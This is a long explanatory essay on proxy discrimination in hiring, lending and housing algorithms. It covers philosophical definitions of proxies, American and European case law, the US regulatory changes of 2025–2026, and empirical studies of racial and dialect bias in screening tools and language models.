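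Hellman allows that Johnson may have a reply, and Johnson's published statements suggest one. Johnson presents the feelings as a fallible but practical guide, useful because people's intuitions are strongest in such cases. Moral discomfort could help to locate a relation that is not itself moral, just as pain helps a doctor locate a fracture. Johnson's condition also contains no instruction about how to treat anyone. According to York University's *Cognitive Science Speaker Series talk examines 'The Proxy Problem' in machine learning*, she holds that proxies represent sensitive features "when and only when" they constitutively depend on discriminatory practices. Someone could apply that condition to first-generation status, conclude that it represents race, and still approve of the university's preference. That position would be coherent only if the theory describes something other than what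 people ought to do.

The reply seems to work in part, but the support group remains a problem because many people find the insurer's practice dubious, even though no history of discrimination explains why the group's members carry the gene. Johnson could say that their feeling is mistaken. She could also appeal to another possibility she mentions, that an algorithm represents the protected attribute itself. If the insurer's model in effect contains an estimate of who has the gene, then it discriminates on genetic grounds in the ordinary way, and we can object to it without a theory of proxies. This would support the view that the practice is dubious, but by the same reasoning many of the blind models described earlier would also count as ordinary discriminators, and the historical condition would matter much less.

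### Who decides which traits are racial?

All five definitions treat A and P as separate things that may or may not be connected. Gamal (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* that this is a mistake for race, because people have always used the supposed proxies to decide someone's race.

In 1920, an Oregon court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the US military, could become a citizen. Federal law restricted naturalisation to white people and people of African birth or descent, and the government appealed. The appeal court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood, born at Amritsar" was a white person, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not. The judges had no separate measurement of Thind's race, so they decided it from his caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace.

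If features like these partly make up race, it makes less sense to ask whether a postcode predicts default "only because of race", or to draw an arrow from race to postcode. Hellman discusses Lily Hu's similar view that some of the correlations a model finds are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. Gamal raises the same difficulty for statistical methods meant to remove race from other features. Pregnancy may be the clearest parallel for sex. It fit Prince and Schwarcz's definition poorly because it is closer to an aspect of sex than a clue to it.

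Hellman thinks her definition makes this dispute less urgent. Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. Philosophers can dispute whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it, but either way we should judge the refusal as discrimination against disabled people. She accepts that this won't settle every case, because a trait might be part of race on a theory like Hu's without expressing the same thing as race.

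Gamal also objects that no formal property turns a variable into a racial proxy, so whoever applies the label makes a political judgement, and that American judges have tended to present theirs as common sense. In Rice v. Cayetano, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let only descendants of people living in Hawaii in 1778 vote for the trustees of an agency serving Indigenous Hawaiians. The state pointed out that the islands' early population was ethnically mixed. Under the rule, a white resident with one sixty-fourth qualifying ancestry could vote, but a person of entirely Polynesian descent whose ancestors had lived elsewhere could not. The Court replied that ancestry did not have to match race perfectly to be a proxy for it.

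Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned differently about the Freedmen's Bureau Acts, which Congress passed after the Civil War to protect people formerly held in slavery. In the 2023 case that ended race-based university admissions, he wrote that these laws were race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves. An imperfect match with race was thus enough to make the Acts neutral, though it had not been enough for the Hawaiian rule. One might reconcile the two conclusions, perhaps by comparing the purposes of the laws, but that would require an argument about what equality demands, and Gamal complains that judges seldom give one. Courts have also declined to treat some features that correlate strongly with race, such as certain hairstyles, as proxies for it.

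The law has no settled definition of a proxy, so the people who build models decide which traits count as one. Some developers remove postcodes in the name of equality but keep other features that are just as strongly correlated with race. Other scholars have called such choices haphazard, but Gamal thinks they follow the developers' own intuitions about race, much as the judges' decisions followed theirs. Intuition is a poor guide to proxies in learned models, where an ordinary combination of purchases may reveal more about race than a postcode does.

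More formal methods still require choices. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy relative to "background knowledge", a set of stated facts about how the variables are related. It proves that there is no proxy if these facts do not mention the protected attribute. Whoever states the facts therefore strongly influences which features can be proxies.

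Gamal makes a strong case that statistics alone cannot identify racial proxies, and the disagreements in the table support this conclusion. Some choices may still be better than others. A developer who removes postcodes could defend the decision by explaining what is wrong with racial discrimination and why lending by postcode is wrong in the same way. Other people could then dispute those reasons. Gamal wants something like this open moral argument, and Hellman's definition requires it.

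But Gamal also fears that arguing over the existing categories will miss new ones. A company can sort people by their online behaviour into groups that match no recognised race, and then treat those groups differently in housing, credit and employment. Gamal describes this as a new form of racialisation. He criticises the US Department of Justice for accepting a narrow and ambiguous idea of a racial proxy in a settlement that left Meta able to create such groups. Whether these groups deserve the same protection as races is debatable, since a group newly invented by an advertiser has no history of slavery or segregation. On Johnson's account, its members would have no grounds to complain about proxies until someone had discriminated against them.

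## When the law treats a proxy as the protected attribute

The woman who was refused a loan can sue without a theory of proxies, but she needs to know how much she must show before the lender has to explain the refusal, and what happens if that explanation is untrue. American judges developed most of the rules in employment cases and often apply them in lending and housing cases.

### From suspicion to a duty to answer

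Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in 1964. He thought the company discriminated, and he joined a protest in which drivers stalled their cars on the roads to its plant. The next year it advertised for mechanics, and Green applied and was unsuccessful. He had no evidence of what the managers were thinking. In McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), the Supreme Court set out how someone in his position could still make a case:

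1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason. The company named the protest.
3. The applicant can then try to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one. The Court suggested that Green look for white workers who had done something similar and whom the company had kept or rehired.

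The facts in step 1 rule out the two most common innocent explanations, that the applicant was unqualified and that there was no vacancy. As in the argument from access, a modest suspicion obliges the employer to explain, but here the suspicion comes from the outcome. Under Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine (1981), the employer only has to produce evidence of a reason, not prove that it was the real one. The applicant still has to persuade the court that discrimination occurred.

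An employee who disproves the employer's reason can still lose. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house in Missouri, convinced a judge that his employer's stated reasons for firing him were false. The judge still ruled against him, because a personal grudge might have explained the dismissal. In 1993 the Supreme Court agreed that a court may find discrimination when the employer's reason is false, but does not have to. In Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing in 2000, it added that a false reason together with the facts from step 1 will often be enough.

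These steps suit a manager who lies about a motive better than a lender with a scoring model. If the lender says it refused the woman because her score was above its cut-off for risk, that is probably true, and it probably treated everybody with that score alike. To find a pretext, she would have to ask why the people who built the model gave it postcodes. Courts have a list of clues for such inquiries from a 1977 zoning case, Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. They consider how unequal the rule's effects are, the history behind it, the events that led up to it, any departure from normal procedure, and what the people involved said at the time. These clues would suggest a discriminatory motive if a lender added postcodes just after its number of Black applicants rose, without checking whether postcodes predicted default, but there would be few of them if it had given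 the software every column of data it had.

The law also covers employers who say they would have rejected the applicant anyway. Under Title VII, an applicant wins if race or sex was "a motivating factor", even alongside legitimate ones. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision regardless, the court cannot award damages or order it to hire the applicant. The court can still declare that the employer broke the law, order some changes and make the employer pay the applicant's legal fees. Congress recognised both complaints described earlier, that the attribute counted and that it changed the result, but reserved most of the compensation for the second. Since 2009, the Supreme Court has required applicants who claim age discrimination to prove that the decision would have been different if their age had not counted.

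### Griggs and the diploma

Until 1965 Duke Power employed Black workers at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, only in the labour department, where the best jobs paid less than the worst jobs in the other operating departments. From 1955 new recruits to those other departments needed a high-school diploma. In 1965 the company extended this requirement to labourers who wanted to transfer, and on the day in July when Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new recruits to pass two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

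In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company's requirements for its better jobs, which included a high school diploma. White employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well, and the company had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance. The timing of the requirements looks suspicious, but the lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the company was paying two thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court held that an employer's good intentions do not save a requirement that excludes Black applicants and has no demonstrated relation to the job.

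So the Court never had to decide whether the diploma was a proxy for race. It might have been one under most of the definitions in the previous section, since segregated schools had given Black residents an inferior education. But the workers could win because requiring a diploma had an unequal effect and the employer failed to justify the requirement. Disparate impact in American law began with this case.

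### Hazen Paper and the pension

The definition of a proxy matters a lot when the claimant has to prove disparate treatment. Walter Biggins was 62 when the Hazen Paper Company fired him in 1986, a few weeks before he would have reached the ten years of service his pension required. A jury found age discrimination, and the appeals court relied heavily on the pension when it upheld the verdict.

As described earlier, the Supreme Court held in 1993 that years of service are distinct from age, so interfering with the pension was not enough. A 35-year-old may have spent his whole career at one firm, while a 60-year-old may have joined last month. Congress had passed the age discrimination act to stop employers from assuming that older people are less productive, and an employer that fires someone to save on a pension assumes nothing of the kind. (Firing him for that reason would break a different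 law, which protects pensions.)

The Court made an exception, mentioned above, for an employer that assumes people with pensions are old. It also left open the case of a pension that vests because of age instead of service. Without one of these, a strong correlation with age was not enough to count as treating people differently by age. By the same reasoning, a lender that uses "years since first credit card" because it predicts repayment does not treat people differently by age, however closely the number correlates with age.

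Biggins could still try to show that his age had influenced the decision in some other way, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the evidence. An applicant assessed by a model that uses a feature correlated with a protected attribute has less evidence, because there may be no remarks or inconsistent treatment to add to the correlation.

### Lending since July 2026

From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test" modelled on Griggs. Under this test, nobody would have had to decide whether the postcode was a proxy. The refused applicant could have pointed to the invented lender's much higher refusal rate for Black applicants. The lender would then have had to show that its rule met a legitimate business need that a less unequal rule could not reasonably meet as well.

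The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency now responsible for most of these rules, removed the test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. Most of the approximately 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, but the agency adopted it unchanged.

The dispute is about what Congress meant when it wrote the credit act in the 1970s. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the housing act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court has treated such phrases as a sign that a law covers effects as well as intent. In the credit act, Congress wrote only that lenders must not "discriminate" on the basis of race, sex and other protected attributes, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. The CFPB also worries that the effects test pushed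 lenders to consider race when setting their policies, to avoid lawsuits.

Opponents cite a 1976 report in which a Senate committee said courts could look at effects and named Griggs as a guide. They also note that punitive damages under the act depend partly on whether a violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB replies that Congress may have meant degrees of intention, such as recklessness and malice.

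The hardest precedent for the CFPB is probably the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the housing act. The Court held that the act's section on home loans covers disparate impact, even though that section, like the credit act, prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if it didn't cover disparate impact, and that the credit act contains nothing similar. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding.

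Under the new official commentary, the act covers neutral criteria only where they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and somebody has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. A borrower whose only claim is under this act must therefore show both that a neutral feature functions as a proxy and that somebody designed or applied it with that intention.

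Consider three lenders that give the southern postcode a lower score:

- An executive at one lender adds postcodes to the model to keep Black applicants away. This is plainly covered, if someone can prove it.
- Another lender supplies postcodes along with fifty other columns, and training gives them weight because they reduce the error. On the most natural reading this is lawful, because nobody intended anything about race.
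- A third lender tests its model, discovers that postcodes predict default only because they indicate race, and keeps them because the predictions are good.

The third lender is the hard case. In Feeney, a case about veterans, the Supreme Court held that foreseeing a harmful effect is different from acting because of it, and this lender could say that it wanted accuracy and merely tolerated the harm. But it now knows that the accuracy comes from race. It resembles the employer in Hazen Paper who targets workers with pensions on the assumption that they are old, and Manhart, a case about women's pensions, established under Title VII that a true generalisation about a group does not excuse discrimination. Whether a court accepts this reasoning may depend on whether it sees a proxy as something a person chooses for its link with race or as something that is useful because of that link.

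The CFPB offers little help with this. Two industry commenters asked it to confirm that a statistical gap alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and it replied that courts are better placed to judge what evidence suffices. It also kept an old sentence in the commentary stating that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". But it deleted the neighbouring sentence, which had warned, while the effects test existed, that neutral factors in such systems could still be open to challenge.

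Lenders also asked whether they could still use "proxy analysis", estimating the demographic make-up of their applicant pool to check their own decisions. The agency declined to add guidance on this. A lender that considered only the credit act might decide it is safer not to test, because a test can produce evidence of what the lender knew. But most lenders have other laws to consider, so one anonymous commenter expected banks to keep their compliance programmes much as they were.

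The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, lists the alternatives in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under the housing act over a mortgage, a home equity loan or a loan for home repairs. For a car loan or a credit card, she must rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the credit act. Every state except Mississippi has some statute on credit discrimination, but not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. Lenders must also still notify people they refuse credit, so our applicant can still learn the lender's main reasons. If "location" is one of them, she will not know why it counted.

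The rule may not last. On 27 May 2026, two advocacy groups and two firms that test models for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). According to NCLC, they argue that the agency contradicted the statute, did not properly answer the comments and had an acting director who lacked the authority to serve. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, so lenders are working under it now. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. The blog expects the loser to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the agency.

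### Housing and the algorithm defence

In Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court warned that a statistical gap is not enough by itself to support a claim under the Fair Housing Act. The claimant must also identify a policy that causes the gap. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) cited this decision when it proposed new rules in August 2019, which included a defence written for algorithms.

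Under that proposal, a landlord or lender could have defeated a disparate impact claim against its model in any of three ways. It could list the model's main inputs, show that none relied materially on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected attribute, and show that the model predicted credit risk or something similarly legitimate. It could show that it was using a recognised outside company's model as intended. Or it could have a neutral expert certify that the model was predictive and free of close proxies.

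The defence based on inputs would have missed the proxies that learned models are most likely to use. In the earlier example, an expert who checked the hundred weak traits one by one could truthfully say that none was a close proxy, although together they identified 98 percent of people correctly. The defence based on an outside supplier would have required the claimant to pursue that supplier, which had made no decision about her.

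HUD dropped the algorithm defence from its final rule in September 2020 but kept a more general defence for policies that predict an outcome. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that rule before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD reinstated its 2013 rule, which has no special provisions for models.

In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact rule. HUD (2026) argues that the rule adds little because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and that judges should decide how such claims work. The proposal was still not final in August, when HUD (2026) reopened comments for 60 days and added a plan to remove disparate impact from its separate rules for organisations that receive its funds. The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from its own rules in December 2025.

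Deleting the rule would not overturn the 2015 decision, and a tenant could still sue. She would lose an official statement of what each side must prove, and probably the help of federal investigators. Local agencies also investigate many complaints, but they depend partly on federal money. The National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026) describes a lawsuit that fifteen states and the District of Columbia filed on 16 March 2026. The plaintiffs say HUD's guidance makes the federal money conditional on limiting enforcement of state protections that go further than the federal act.

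### Hiring after the executive order

All these changes follow Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On 30 September that year, the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. It has also said it will not start or continue lawsuits on that basis, as Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Divergent Paths* reports.

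On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection unconstitutional. Employers had used these guidelines for decades to check whether a test with unequal results measured ability to do the job. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, a law firm's account, reports the department's view that unequal effects may help to "smoke out intentional discrimination" when they are strong evidence of it, but cannot create liability by themselves. On that view, Griggs would have depended on why the company tightened its requirements in 1965, a question the Court did not need to decide.

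A Justice Department opinion cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue over it themselves, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes. But they lose an agency that can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. That loss matters a good deal when a rejected applicant has seen only an automated email.

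Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, is bringing a case of this kind. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He does not say that the software received his race or age, but his applications showed when he graduated and that he attended Morehouse, a historically Black college. Some employers also made him take personality tests that he thinks could reveal his illness.

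In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley's disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, since they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Little of the case would have survived if courts had to treat hiring the way the CFPB now treats lending.

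In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, but did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age act's disparate impact provision protects employees but not applicants, though their decisions do not bind a judge in California.

Some states now address proxies in their own employment law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and, separately, from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. They forbid employers to use a proxy that discriminates, subject to any defence the law otherwise provides.

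Illinois's rule risks covering too few proxies, and California's too many. An Illinois employer knows exactly which proxy to avoid, but if it removes zip codes, retraining the model can shift their weight onto shopping habits, which only the general ban on discriminatory effects would cover. California's definition includes shopping habits, along with many useful features that happen to correlate with a protected attribute. Whether an employer may use such a feature therefore depends mostly on whether the proxy discriminates and on the employer's defences.

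New Jersey's disparate impact rules do not rely on the word "proxy". They apply to automated hiring tools, landlords' screening criteria and lending standards, according to JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. A practice with a legitimate purpose can still be unlawful under them if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve that purpose. Texas's AI statute, by contrast, prohibits systems built or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The National Law Review reports that under the statute a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. A company that uses the same hiring model in both states may therefore have to justify the model's disparate impact in New Jersey but only its own intent in Texas.

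### Criteria meant to help

The CFPB's sentence about proxies comes almost word for word from the Attorney General's July 2025 memorandum on organisations that receive federal funds. In *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination*, Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies to follow the memorandum. He also signed the new lending rule as acting director of the CFPB.

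The Attorney General was mainly concerned with criteria that help disadvantaged groups. Her examples include a university that asks job applicants to demonstrate "cultural competence", a programme that favours people who write about obstacles tied to their race, and an organisation that recruits in certain areas mainly because of who lives there. She also says that a scholarship may not target "underserved geographic areas" if its founders chose those areas to attract more students of a particular race. She advises organisations to check neutral criteria for proxies before adopting them and to record what they find. This advice is not binding, but the department warns that an organisation can lose its grants for unlawful practices.

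The memorandum contains two versions of the test. The summary uses the wording about intention that the CFPB later adopted. The detailed section requires only that an organisation deliberately select criteria because they "correlate with, replicate, or are used as substitutes for" a protected attribute. This version could cover an employer that replaces a diploma requirement with another measure of ability partly because more Black applicants meet it, a change that Griggs and the search for less discriminatory alternatives might seem to encourage. The Department of Justice has similarly advised federal agencies not to use neutral policies "designed or targeted to favor particular demographic groups".

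An intention-based rule applies equally to help and harm on paper, but the evidence will often differ. People who set out to help a group tend to announce it in board papers and press releases. People who set out to exclude one usually keep quiet, and a learned model has no purpose to record. A bank that markets loans in the southern postcode because many Black families live there could therefore be easier to accuse under the CFPB's sentence than a bank whose model marks the same postcode down. The same rule also stops commercial lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for the special credit programmes that the act allows. (Whether a lender may use race to correct a biased model is a further question.)

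Courts have not fully accepted the Attorney General's view. In 2020 Thomas Jefferson, a selective public high school in Virginia, replaced its entrance tests with a system that reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school. Officials had said they wanted a more diverse intake, and the share of offers going to Asian American applicants fell from 73 to 54 percent. A coalition of parents sued, arguing that the neutral criteria were proxies for race. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2023, partly because Asian Americans still received a larger share of offers than their share of applications. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but two justices dissented, so the question may well return.

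In September 2026 the attorneys general of fourteen states, including Massachusetts, New York and California, replied to the federal campaign as a whole in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact is constitutional and that neither the President nor an agency can change a statute by order or memorandum. They also defend collecting data to check for unfair effects. Like the Justice Department, they think that unequal effects can help to expose hidden intentions. They disagree with the Department about rules that have no bad intention behind them, which include most learned proxies. The states would still prohibit such a rule if it does unnecessary harm.

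### Europe: no intention required

In June 1981 Elisabeth Dekker applied to teach at a Dutch training centre for young adults. The selection committee thought her the best candidate, but she had told them she was three months pregnant. The centre's insurer would not cover her pay during maternity leave, because the absence was foreseeable when she applied, and the centre said it could not afford both her and a replacement. It hired one of the other candidates, all of whom were women.

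The European Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire Dekker because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. Only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so it did not matter that no man had applied or that the employer was not hostile to women. The cost of employing her did not justify the refusal, and she did not have to prove that the employer was at fault.

The US Supreme Court had reasoned the other way in the 1970s. It held that a benefits plan that excluded pregnancy did not discriminate by sex, because the plan divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, and the second group included women. Congress overrode this ruling for employment in 1978 by adding pregnancy to the definition of sex in Title VII. American workers therefore get the protection that Dekker won in court from a statute, and Congress has to pass another one to cover each similar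 trait.

European lawyers describe pregnancy as "inextricably linked" to sex. The link runs in only one direction, since everyone the centre's rule could exclude was a woman, but most women are not pregnant at any given time. This standard is looser than the definition by Datta and colleagues, which requires the proxy and the attribute to predict each other. It also gives the result most people expect for pregnancy, unlike the definition by Prince and Schwarcz.

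British judges reached a similar result in 1990. Eastleigh council let people of state pension age swim free at its pool, when women reached that age at 60 and men at 65. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that it had discriminated directly against Mr James, since he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

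Weerts and colleagues apply the idea to models by splitting it into capacity and use. A claimant would have to show that a feature or combination of features is linked closely enough to the protected attribute (capacity), and that the model actually treats people differently because of it (use). If she succeeds, the lender generally cannot defend itself by proving that the model is accurate. This approach does not require anyone to have chosen the proxy, so it can cover proxies that a model learned by itself.

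It is uncertain how closely a proxy must match the protected attribute. In the example of a former boys' school, attendance combined with age reveals sex almost perfectly, but a few older women may have been pupils. A hundred purchases that together identify race 98 percent of the time are even further from the certainty in Dekker. If a court required certainty, using most proxies in learned models would count only as indirect discrimination, which a lender can justify. If it accepted 98 percent, it would have to explain why 90 percent was not enough.

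Two judgments about ethnicity suggest that the answer does not depend on percentages alone. In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company called CHEZ placed its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at eye level elsewhere. The company said this was to prevent theft. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained, and in 2015 the European Court of Justice held that she could. It also held that the policy was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the ethnicity of most residents. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider, among other things, that the company seemed to regard theft as mainly a Roma problem and had offered no evidence of theft in this district.

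This case is the nearest European equivalent to redlining. A district is not inextricably linked to ethnicity in the way that pregnancy is linked to sex, so the claimant also needed evidence of the reason for the policy to show direct discrimination. That makes the European position on postcodes closer to the American one than the Dekker case suggests. The difference is that even if the reason turned out to be innocent, the company would still have had to justify the policy under the rules on indirect discrimination. The Court doubted that it could, because the measure was so offensive to everyone in the district.

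In the other case, a Danish lender, Jyske Finans, asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity when he wanted to buy a car, but did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The Court decided in 2017 that country of birth does not by itself determine ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. Many people would call country of birth a more obvious proxy for ethnicity than a postcode. Unlike the electricity company, however, the lender applied its rule to everyone born outside a group of European countries, and the Court would not assume that this disadvantaged any particular ethnic group.

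Once a European claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove there was none, whereas an American employer only has to offer a reason. Opacity can help create a presumption of discrimination. At the Danish company Danfoss, women earned 6.85 percent less than men on average, and nobody outside management could tell how the company calculated individual pay supplements. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that when a pay system is completely opaque, an average gap between men and women across a fairly large number of employees is enough to make the employer prove that the system is fair.

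A rejected applicant rarely has averages for different groups of applicants. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice for the same job at a German software firm and was turned down both times without an interview. She asked who had been hired and on what criteria, but the firm did not tell her. In 2012 the Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a judge could treat the firm's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

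## Proxies found in hiring, lending and housing systems

Galina Meister never learned why the software firm turned her down, and few rejected applicants do. The public learns about proxies in working systems from leaks, experiments, lawsuits and the occasional company that shares its data. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the claim that a system produces unequal results for different races and the claim that it does so by relying on variables that function as proxies for race. People often confuse the two. Anyone with the results and the applicants' races can check for unequal results by counting. Showing that a proxy produced them requires evidence of what the system responded to, and the best evidence comes from changing the suspected proxy while keeping everything else the same.

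### Words on a résumé

In 2014 Amazon's engineers started building a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

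The word "women's" has no bearing on whether someone can write software, so the tool most likely penalised it because few of the people Amazon had hired before were women. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, lists the tool among systems that replicate discrimination in past human decisions. The model trained on the clerks' interest rates did the same. The engineers neutralised the words they had found but could not be sure that the tool would not find others, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The account comes from people involved who spoke to a reporter, and nobody has published how much the word lowered a candidate's star rating.

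### Dialect as a signal of race

Companies now use language models to read applications, and these models can pick up race from how a sentence is phrased. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which people hear speakers of two dialects and judge what they are like. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, many of them matched in meaning. For example, a model might be given "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and, separately, the same sentence beginning "I am". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared the models' predictions about the writers, including which jobs would suit them.

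Every model Hofmann and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, was less likely to associate writers of African American English with any job. The average difference was small, but the jobs the models associated least with the dialect, such as professor and economist, required a degree, while those they associated most with it, such as cook and guard, did not. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the adjectives the models favoured were all positive, but they were all negative when the models had only the dialect to go on. The researchers think that training both models on human feedback, which rewards answers people like, hid the stereotypes without removing them.

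Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general tendency of models to mark down non-standard writing could not explain their results. They tested this explanation with texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts full of random errors.

Newer models have the same problem. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg gave the models 15 short self-introductions, each in both dialects, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. When the introduction was in African American English, the models classified the writer as hireable 30.5 percentage points less often and the tone as professional 77 points less often. All 19 models showed both gaps, though the hireability gap was statistically significant in only 14.

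Törnberg also ran a more familiar paired test, using texts that differed only in a person's first name. Here the bias on hireability was reversed. Compared with people with white names, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable, by 3.1 points on average, and people with Arab names as more hireable by 7.6 points. Törnberg suspects that companies have trained their models against the best-known test of racial bias and have overcorrected. An employer who tested a model only with names could conclude that it slightly favours Black applicants, even though it marked down applicants who wrote in the dialect.

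The dialect gap is probably smaller in real job applications. Törnberg deliberately filled the texts with features of African American English, and few people write a cover letter that way. Hofmann and colleagues found that the stereotypes grew stronger as the number of such features rose, so a letter with only one or two should draw a smaller penalty. But recruiters usually want candidates ranked against each other, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the penalty grows when a model compares texts in the two dialects instead of judging each separately.

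It is less clear how much of the penalty is about race, because a dialect also carries information about schooling, class and how formal the writer means to be. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate race from prestige by adding Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on. They gave ten models 260 statements in each of these varieties and in both American dialects, then measured how likely the models were to describe the writer, as a tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" or "shady".

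Both Pidgin and African American English made negative words more likely than standard American English did. Nigerian Standard English made them less likely, although its speakers are also Black, which suggests that the models did not react only to signs that a writer was Black. Prestige does not explain everything either, because the two penalised varieties were linked to different insults. Among words describing speakers as neighbours, the one whose probability rose most was "foreign" for Pidgin and "shady" for African American English.

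This evidence is weaker than Törnberg's. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those the researchers got by changing a trivial detail such as a favourite colour. Pidgin made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. Pidgin and African American English were also the hardest for the models to predict, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the penalty. The experiment measured word probabilities rather than decisions about tenants.

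### One supplier, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real applicants, unlike these experiments, in which the applicants were invented. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screened candidates for 156 employers, and cover about four million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees. On average, the models did not recommend 42 percent of applicants, who then had little chance of reaching a human recruiter.

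Overall, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That is above 0.8, the level below which American regulators have long seen a sign of possible discrimination. But an average over many jobs can hide disparities in individual jobs. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a system that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

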